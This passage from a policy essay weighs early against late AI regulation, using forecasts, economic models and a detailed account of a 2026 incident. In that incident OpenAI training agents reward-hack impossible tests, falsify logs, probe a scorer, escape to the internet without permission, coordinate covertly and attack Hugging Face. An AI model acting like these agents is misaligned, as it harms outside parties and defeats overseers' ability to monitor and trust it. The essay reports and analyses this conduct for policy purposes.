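A developer can sometimes correct a failure without understanding it. OpenAI, for example, corrected a failure in GPT-4o just by restoring the previous version. But this doesn't help if every version has the fault, and it doesn't ensure that the next model will be free of it.

Developers hope AI will help them find the causes of failures, but Wentworth doubts that people could judge that help. He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which looks to him like a strange ritual. One AI warns him the powder will explode, and another tells him the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and the only experiment he could run is to mix explosives at home. Asking human experts doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who knows little about a field can't easily tell good experts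 from bad ones.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said he hired Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, to study debate at OpenAI as a way of checking answers that a judge could not check alone. Two people debated the solution to a physics problem, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The dishonest debater could win by giving a long, plausible argument whose flaw neither debater could find, since the honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Barnes had fixed several other weaknesses by trial and error before getting stuck on this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

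Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is trying to study such obstacles before they cause harm. It plans to run small experiments that imitate a problem expected in AI beyond human level, and to model mathematically which training methods would fail at that level. This work could provide some of the evidence that developers cannot get from current models, but only about obstacles that somebody has already thought of.

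Some failures might have no single cause. In a passage Wentworth quotes, Christiano observes that trial and error can teach an AI how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, since votes are easy to count, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As AI gets better at meeting measurable targets, it might raise people's reported sense of security by hiding crimes from them. People would survive this kind of failure, at least at first, but Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

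### Would a fix arrive in time?

METR tracks AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. It measures or estimates how long each task takes a person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubles every four months. METR (2026) found a longer doubling time, 196 days, for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

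If models can now do tasks that take a person *H* hours, and that length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months they will be able to do tasks that take a person *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. Suppose models can now do eight-hour tasks and a law takes two years to pass and come into force. If the length doubles every four months, it would double six times in those two years, from one working day to 64, or about three months of work. If it doubles about every six and a half months, it would reach 13 working days.

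| Time until the law applies | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months, the time from California's veto of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53 | 13 times | 5 times |
| 24 months, the assumed case | 64 times | 13 times |
| 36 months, slightly less than the EU's AI Act took to become law | 512 times | 48 times |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that legislators write the rule for today's models without revising it. It covers mostly software tasks, at a success rate that few employers would accept. A 10 per cent error in a four-month doubling time would put two-year growth anywhere from 44-fold to 102-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The starting length is even less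 certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Difficulty also doesn't rise in proportion to task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The evidence on very long tasks is thin. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It added much longer tasks that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

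Researchers also disagree about what training models on longer tasks means for safety. Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, has argued that models trained on tasks of up to a month are unlikely to learn to take over the world, because that would take longer. Irving replies that Shah confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model could spend a week writing a plan that lasts years, then carry it out a week at a time.

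METR's November results give some support to people who expect slower change. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need judgment, which is harder to train because a computer can't easily check the answers. If better AI depends on judgment, governments may have more time than the doubling rate suggests.

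In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that even the lower figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects much less time. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. A law taking effect two years from now, in December 2028, would come about a year after the start of 2028. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up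 one company's research. Before the update, even the author who expected such a researcher soonest put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50 per cent. Forecasts that change this much in one update could change back.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress happening in ten years, while people and governments still make decisions at their usual speed. A law that took two years to enact would come into force after 20 years' worth of change at the normal pace. They think governments can leave some problems until aligned superintelligent AI is available to help, but that other problems will arrive before then, and some opportunities to deal with them will close early.

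Some corrections don't require a new law. The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the European market, and a developer can withdraw a model from its own service within days. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 40 per cent in 60 days and 64-fold in two years. A government that gives an agency such powers beforehand can therefore still correct a good deal after a failure, as long as somebody notices the failure.

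A developer can also correct only the copies it controls. In Patel's interview, Christiano warns that if China stole a superintelligence during its development, an American company that saw its own models going wrong could no longer slow down safely. He wants AI companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets.

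## Which failures were predicted, and what the incidents of 2026 changed

Waiting to learn from failures is harder to defend if somebody had already predicted them. Critics of iterative regulation say that researchers described the main dangers of AI years ago, so a government that waits for each one to appear accepts harm to learn what it already knew. Whether this criticism is fair depends on how specific the predictions were. A forecaster can be right about the kind of failure without knowing when it will happen or what form it will take. Knowing the kind is enough to fund research, but to write a rule, officials also need to know the form in enough detail to say what a developer must do or stop doing. They often don't need to know the date, as with building standards for earthquakes.

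### Four predictions and what became of them

One of the best-documented predictions is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to raise its score without doing the task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess, and so disables its own vision. They suggested isolating a system from whatever scores it, and leaving deliberate weaknesses as tripwires so that developers could stop a system as soon as it exploited one.

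The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with bad aims might behave well in tests while it was weak. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, predicted that over about the next five years attackers would automate laborious work such as writing phishing emails tailored to one victim. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that within two or three years AI might fill in the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks.

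| Failure | Kind predicted | Date predicted | Form predicted | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes, in 2016 | No | Partly: one system tampering with its own score | About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on a test |
| Deception under testing | Yes, in 2014 | No | Poorly: Bostrom had in mind an AI that later seizes power | Models recognise some tests, and some agents falsified records of their work |
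| AI-enabled cyberattack | Yes, in 2018 | By about 2023, which was early | Partly: people attacking with AI's help | State-backed Chinese hackers used Claude for most of the work in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025; in July 2026 agents attacked without orders |
| AI-enabled bioweapons | Yes, by 2023 | 2025 or 2026 | Well enough to test: help that a novice could not get elsewhere | Developers could not rule out such help in 2025 and added safeguards; in June 2026 Amodei still expected the danger to come |

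Biological weapons are the best case for acting in advance. The prediction was precise enough for companies to test, and they added safeguards without waiting for an attack. But nobody can tell whether those safeguards have stopped anyone or whether no attack was coming.

These four are also a favourable sample, because people remember the warnings that came true. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. By the time the largest version came out, the company had found no strong evidence of misuse. Criminals do use later models to write scams, so OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but several years early. If a legislature had responded in 2019 by requiring licences for any text generator of GPT-2's size, 1.5 billion parameters, the law would now cover models small enough to run on a phone and would probably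 contain nothing about agents.

### How the attack on Hugging Face happened

The attack of July 2026 is a better test of the critics' objection than a list of forecasts, because OpenAI's staff saw parts of it weeks beforehand. OpenAI gave this sequence in a technical report on 26 August:

- **8 May:** An agent in training, stuck on a task that OpenAI had made impossible by mistake, tried to reach the internet and failed. Within days, agents were leaving one another notes.
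- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet. At about the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a set of hacking tests and to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the tests need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They shut it down, restricted what agents could do, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
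- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then cut them off.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it.
- **19 July:** OpenAI received another alert, this time because agents were attacking its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the two cases and told Hugging Face.
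- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

The hacking tests came from a collection called ExploitGym. In each test, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one started the message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the rest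 ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or falsify the record. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the codes. OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, but METR concludes that its main purpose was to find out how the scorer worked. About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained falsified entries, and the falsifications it noticed were all small experiments. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, three agents considered warning a human, but none did.

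This was reward hacking, but the robot in the 2016 paper worked alone, while in July hundreds of agents divided up the work and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that parts of it surprised even her. OpenAI's training had contributed by sometimes rewarding agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

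### Who had been warned

OpenAI first noticed the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack, and the June alert came two weeks before it. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were communicating or why that mattered.

Months before the attack, two employees had also emailed top executives that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of a *New York Times* report on the emails. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no extra security measures followed. As the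 *Times* describes them, the emails did not predict an attack on another company.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He also said it needed to improve faster, according to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Had Staff Warnings Before Its AI Went Out of Control*, a Chinese summary of the *Times* report. But several outside researchers told the *Times* that OpenAI had at first disregarded their findings.

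A useful rule could have required developers to stop a test and tell a regulator whenever an agent reached the internet without permission. Because the rule would apply however the agent got there, nobody would have needed to foresee 700 agents to write it. It would have applied in late May, whereas a rule triggered by serious harm to another company would have applied only in July. It would also have meant that the decision of 27 June was not left to the on-call team.

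OpenAI had published evidence for such a rule. Its safety report on o1-preview, a model from September 2024, describes a hacking exercise that a bug had made impossible. The model used a badly configured part of the test system to get the answer anyway. OpenAI judged the behaviour benign but noted that it had elements of power-seeking, because the model gathered more resources when it could not reach its goal as intended. The critics of waiting are largely right in this case, because developers and officials knew enough about the form of the attack to write a rule, even though nobody predicted its scale.

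### What outside investigators could check

Much of this account comes from OpenAI, and METR could check only some of it. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. OpenAI limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards and response. The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report points out any redactions that are important to its conclusions.

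The investigators also had to deal with about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model missed data, invented differences between two sets of records, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it lied. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Their main objection is that OpenAI chose its own investigators and decided what the investigators saw.

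METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that while drafting its report, it considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR says this affected some of its judgments, but it stands by its conclusions. It thinks a thorough inquiry would let outsiders run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

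### What companies did next

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July, and on 18 August it announced stronger security and monitoring for its test environments. On 20 September a model escaped again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent working on an information-search task, supposedly offline, sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted a gap in its controls and again paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's training had already penalised such escapes, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (2026).

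By September, after two months of repairs, OpenAI had become much better at detecting an escape, but it still could not reliably prevent one or stop it quickly. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents had reached the internet again. In September, its monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports.

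The company also disclosed more, though often under pressure. Three days after its first statement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed credentials. On 5 August it revealed that the trouble went back to May (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*), and three weeks later it acknowledged the missed signals. In early September Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Within two weeks the company published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents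 going rogue*). By late September the total had reached dozens, and some had affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

The clearest case of prevention came from a threshold that OpenAI had set before the hack. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had not been involved in the hack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. In September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. No regulator had ordered these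 delays, but nobody can know whether OpenAI would have made the same decisions without the publicity after the hack.

Qianlong reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. By the end of September, Anthropic's public count had risen to four. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

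Three escapes in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer who tested a model 10,000 times would have about an 81 per cent chance of seeing no escape. But runs aren't independent when agents can communicate. In July one agent started a message board that about 1,200 agents used, so a low rate of escapes among separate agents may be a poor guide to the risk from a large group.

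### What governments did next

Governments have been slower to respond. A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The White House Accord is voluntary, California's governor has asked agencies for recommendations, and the proposals for bans and limits on computing power are still bills. None of these requires a developer to stop a test when its agents escape.

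Less than five months have passed, which is too little time to conclude from the lack of a new law that politicians ignored the warning. But the delay does show that binding rules take a long time to follow a warning if nobody has prepared them beforehand. The European Commission can act sooner because it already had powers when the attack happened, although they may not cover a model that OpenAI used only for research. So far, the attack has led companies to disclose more and take some real precautions, while governments have offered little beyond promises and plans to investigate.

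### Whether small failures teach

People who favour learning from failures can point out that the attack injured nobody, did very little economic damage, and led OpenAI to repair weaknesses that a more capable model might have exploited later. Ordinary defences also worked, since Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the attack as proof that companies can't solve AI safety in secret and that every defender needs access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policies are based on a similar idea.

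Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI ignored a foreseeable failure. He blames the company's greed and the government's failure to stop it, and wants OpenAI to replace its management. The consultant Jev Wray (2026) argues more generally in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* that adding restrictions after a failure is not enough. He cites a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, which is weak evidence of growing danger because more use of AI and better reporting would also raise the count.

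OpenAI learned from the attack, but it had already had three chances to learn from smaller failures. A team noticed the problem in late May, but there is no sign that testing changed. The tests continued in June. In July the company patched the flaws it had found and restarted within two days. It paused training only after another company made a failure public. OpenAI therefore learned very little from small failures until outsiders knew about them, which is a serious problem for any policy that relies on developers to learn from their own mistakes.

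The next warning shot may also do more damage. Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most of the older warnings, his includes a kind of failure, the form it would take and a date. But he was describing what agents could do, so he may have been right about the danger even if no such attack happens by the end of September 2027.

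## How to weigh acting too early against acting too late

How a government should resolve the evidence dilemma depends on how likely it is to act too early or too late, how bad each mistake would be, and whether anyone could undo it. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly for environmental policy, and since 2023 several have built models of AI. Their advice ranges from adopting AI over half a century to adopting it at once, mainly because their assumptions differ.

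### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice calls for more caution than its average payoff suggests. Suppose a government could dam a wild valley for a net benefit of 10. There is a one-in-three chance that people will later value the untouched valley at 24, and otherwise they will not value it at all. Preserving the valley is worth 8 on average, so building the dam looks better.

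But suppose the government will learn the valley's value in a few years, and that the delay would only reduce the dam's benefit to 9. If it waits, it can keep the valley if people value it and build the dam if they don't. That is worth 14 on average (a third of 24 plus two thirds of 9), or 4 more than building now. Economists call this gain option value. It exists because the government expects to learn more by waiting, and because it can build a dam later but can't bring back the valley.

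If building superintelligence is like building the dam, option value is a reason to hold off. But regulation can be irreversible too, as the environmental economist Charles Kolstad pointed out about climate policy in 1996. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. There is also a reason to wait, because companies can't recover the money they spend on equipment to cut emissions if the danger proves small. Irreversibility can therefore favour acting early or waiting, depending on which loss is larger and harder to undo.

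Both kinds of loss are possible with AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing a model that people could use for attack or defence. Publishing the model's parameters is irreversible, but keeping it under one company's control could also do lasting damage, for example if a government captured the company. Commey's baseline sets the damage from company control at zero, which favours restriction, but other runs vary it.

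### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody stops it, the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units. A temporary restriction causes a loss of 20 units and gives researchers enough time to find the danger and remove it. The government can impose the restriction now, or wait and impose it only if the danger becomes clear in time, which happens with probability *q*.

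If the government restricts first, it pays 20 whether or not the danger is real. If it waits, its expected cost is:

0.05 × (20*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)) = 50 − 49*q*

If the government has less than about a 61 per cent chance (*q*) of catching a real danger in time, restricting the AI first leads to a smaller expected loss than waiting. The government should then restrict the AI even though it is probably safe.

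Acting in time requires somebody to notice the danger, which may be hard if models behave differently when tested, and the government to act before the catastrophe. A country that needs two years to pass a law may have a low *q* even if the warning is obvious. Incident reporting, triggers and an agency that can already halt a model all raise *q*. They make waiting safer, which gives people who want to wait a good reason to support them.

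The answer also depends heavily on the chance of danger. If it is 1 per cent, waiting has the lower expected loss whatever *q* is. If it is 50 per cent, restricting first has the lower expected loss unless *q* is above 0.98. Yudkowsky, who thinks the first serious failure would kill everyone, would choose a high chance of danger and a *q* near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose a high *q* and would object to putting a number on the danger.

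The result reverses if nobody learns anything during the restriction. The government then loses 20 and faces the same choice as before, so restricting first has an expected loss of 70 − 49*q*, which is always 20 more than waiting. If the restriction instead leads researchers to find and remove a real danger with probability *s*, restricting first is worthwhile only if *s* × (50 − 49*q*) is greater than 20. This means *s* has to be above 40 per cent if waiting would never reveal the danger in time, and above 78 per cent if waiting would reveal it half the time.

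A pause is therefore hard to defend without a plan for using the time. A permanent ban doesn't need one, because it prevents the catastrophe even if researchers learn nothing. But it would cost far more than 20.

The example also assumes that the restriction stops everybody. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something comparable elsewhere. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years. After one year, 61 per cent of the attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of the defenders. These rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a restriction aimed at the most dangerous attackers could leave defenders further behind, although it would still slow down less capable criminals.

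### Whether people learn by waiting or by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger simply by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should adopt the technology when:

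gain this year > *p* × *a* × *k* × *L*

Here *p* is the current probability that the technology will bring a disaster, *a* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is going to be one, *k* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and *L* is the lifetime loss from being stuck. In their illustration, *p* starts at 20 per cent, *a* is 5 per cent and *k* is 50 per cent. This year's gain then has to exceed 0.5 per cent of the lifetime loss. After 20 years without a disaster, *p* falls to about 8 per cent and adoption becomes easier to justify.

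With these figures, and with damage of one to five times a sector's output, it is best to adopt the new technology very slowly. If it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60. More promising technology calls for more caution because the damage grows with its capabilities, while a short delay loses little of a long and prosperous future. This depends on the damage being large, and in sectors where it would be smaller than output, faster growth justifies more adoption.

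Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax adoption in each sector, or ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Their model is less suited to superintelligence than to ordinary AI. Years without a disaster are reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have caused one by then. A misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity would also cause no disasters during those years, so *p* should fall more slowly than in their calculation.

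Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that people discover harms by using AI. In his model there are two periods, and the chance of discovering a real harm in the first equals the rate of adoption. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, *p* the probability that it is, and *β* the weight people give to the second period. If they can reverse their decision, they should adopt AI fully when:

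*b* − *pd* + *β*(1 − *p*)*b* > 0

The expression *b* − *pd* is the expected result of the first period. The rest is the benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be harmless. For example, suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and *β* is 0.9. Without any learning, people should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If they learn from use and can stop, that threshold rises to 39 per cent. If they learn but can't stop, they should adopt it fully only below 15 per cent, though above that it can still be worth adopting a little in order to learn.

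Gans and the two other economists therefore disagree mainly about where the evidence comes from. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That seems right, but the model assumes that society survives into the second period and can use what it learned. Gans himself notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern future systems, not current AI.

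He also finds that if people can reverse adoption, spending money on reducing the damage from AI weakens the case for adopting it quickly in order to learn, because there is less damage to discover. Advocates of resilience who want both strong defences and rapid release therefore can't claim the full benefit of each.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or needs a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes. For very capable systems, though, even the trial could be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

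### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Suppose the AI raises consumption by *g* a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of *x*. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The society should continue as long as:

*x* × *v* < *g*

An American values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio of the two, *v*, is roughly 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent, the society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10.

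How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives. If every doubling of consumption improves well-being by the same amount, the society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being has an upper limit, the society should stop much sooner. In one such case, it stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

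Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for different benefits:

| What AI would bring | Almost no limit to well-being | Upper limit on well-being | Upper limit, reached sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10 per cent, and half the present death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

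Unless wealth can raise well-being almost without limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. So the economic case for risking superintelligence depends much more on medical advances than on growth. If less capable AI could deliver most of the same cures, that case would be much weaker.

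### How long to wait for safer superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, relies on longer lives even more heavily. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive and compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, a launch with probability *P* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when:

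(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *P* below about 97 per cent, but that threshold depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

Waiting for safety research is usually better than either choice. Let *p* now be the risk of launching immediately, *r* the rate at which research reduces that risk, *m₀* the present death rate (1/40 a year) and *m₁* the death rate after success (1/1,400). The best time to wait is:

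*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise, people should wait until another year of research would save no more lives than that year's ordinary deaths would cost. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives:

| How much research reduces the risk each year | Best time to wait | Risk remaining at launch |
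|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 50% |
| 10 per cent | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50 per cent | About 4 years | 3% |

Very slow progress favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves so little. The worked example reverses in the same way when nobody learns anything. Even if safety research is unlikely to succeed, the formula recommends a ban only when the starting risk is extremely high. It also allows a launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone after nine years of steady progress.

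Better medicine would make it worth waiting longer. If doctors could halve the current death rate without superintelligence, the best wait in the middle row would rise from about 9 years to about 15.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Supporters of pacing would slow down earlier. Bostrom's plan assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it, and the escapes of 2026 make that assumption harder to accept.

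### What drives each disagreement

| Disagreement | Quantity that drives it | Early restriction looks better when |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to restrict AI before there is clear evidence of danger | The chance of seeing the danger in time | The chance is low |
| Whether a pause is worth its cost | How much researchers learn during it | They can find and remove the danger |
| Whether to adopt AI slowly or quickly | Where evidence of harm comes from | Tests and time reveal harm without wide use |
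| How much extinction risk growth can justify | How soon extra wealth stops improving lives | It stops soon |
| How long to delay superintelligence | How many years of life it would add | It would add few, or other medicine could add them |

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, because researchers can measure how often tests catch a deliberately planted fault or how quickly agencies respond to an incident. Others depend on how much a technology that doesn't yet exist would lengthen people's lives, which nobody can measure.

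### Invented probabilities

Jones calls the extinction risks in his model "completely made up", and his results are very sensitive to them. A society whose well-being can rise without limit should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 per cent a year, but should never start if it is 2 per cent. No known method could tell those two risks apart. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 per cent, and doubled that figure to include lesser disasters.

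Coding errors can also change the results of these calculations. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to work out when a pause would be best. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code, and pausing became the best choice in some cases where it had not been before.

A model is still useful if the best policy in it stays the same over a wide range of probabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether an AI company should take computing power for safety research from its customers or from its work on more capable models. In the main scenario, giving safety research more of the customers' share, especially early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the same policy reduces it to 14 per cent. The point at which taking the computing power from capability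 research becomes better is also the same. The starting risks are judgments, as Gan says, but people who disagree about them could still agree on the policy.

### Losses without an upper limit

Cost-benefit analysis works badly when a loss could be almost unlimited. Suppose the catastrophe in the worked example causes a loss of 1 million instead of 1,000. Restricting first then has the lower expected loss unless waiting has a more than 99.96 per cent chance of revealing the danger in time. If waiting would never reveal it in time, a 1-in-50,000 chance of danger would be enough to justify the restriction.

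The climate economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that the expected loss from very unlikely disasters can have no upper limit. An analyst who accepts this would give up nearly everything for a small reduction in risk. To avoid that conclusion, the analyst has to cap the loss, and the choice of cap may then determine how much to give up.

The possibility of unlimited losses doesn't always favour restricting superintelligence, because delaying it could also lead to such losses. Superintelligence might prevent a pandemic or a war that would otherwise end humanity.

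One way to cap spending on precautions is to use the value that governments put on preventing a death. American estimates are about $10 million, which would make the loss of 8 billion people worth $80 quadrillion. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would then be worth $8 trillion. That figure, which leaves out people not yet born, is enough to justify expensive precautions but not unlimited ones.

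### Whose welfare counts

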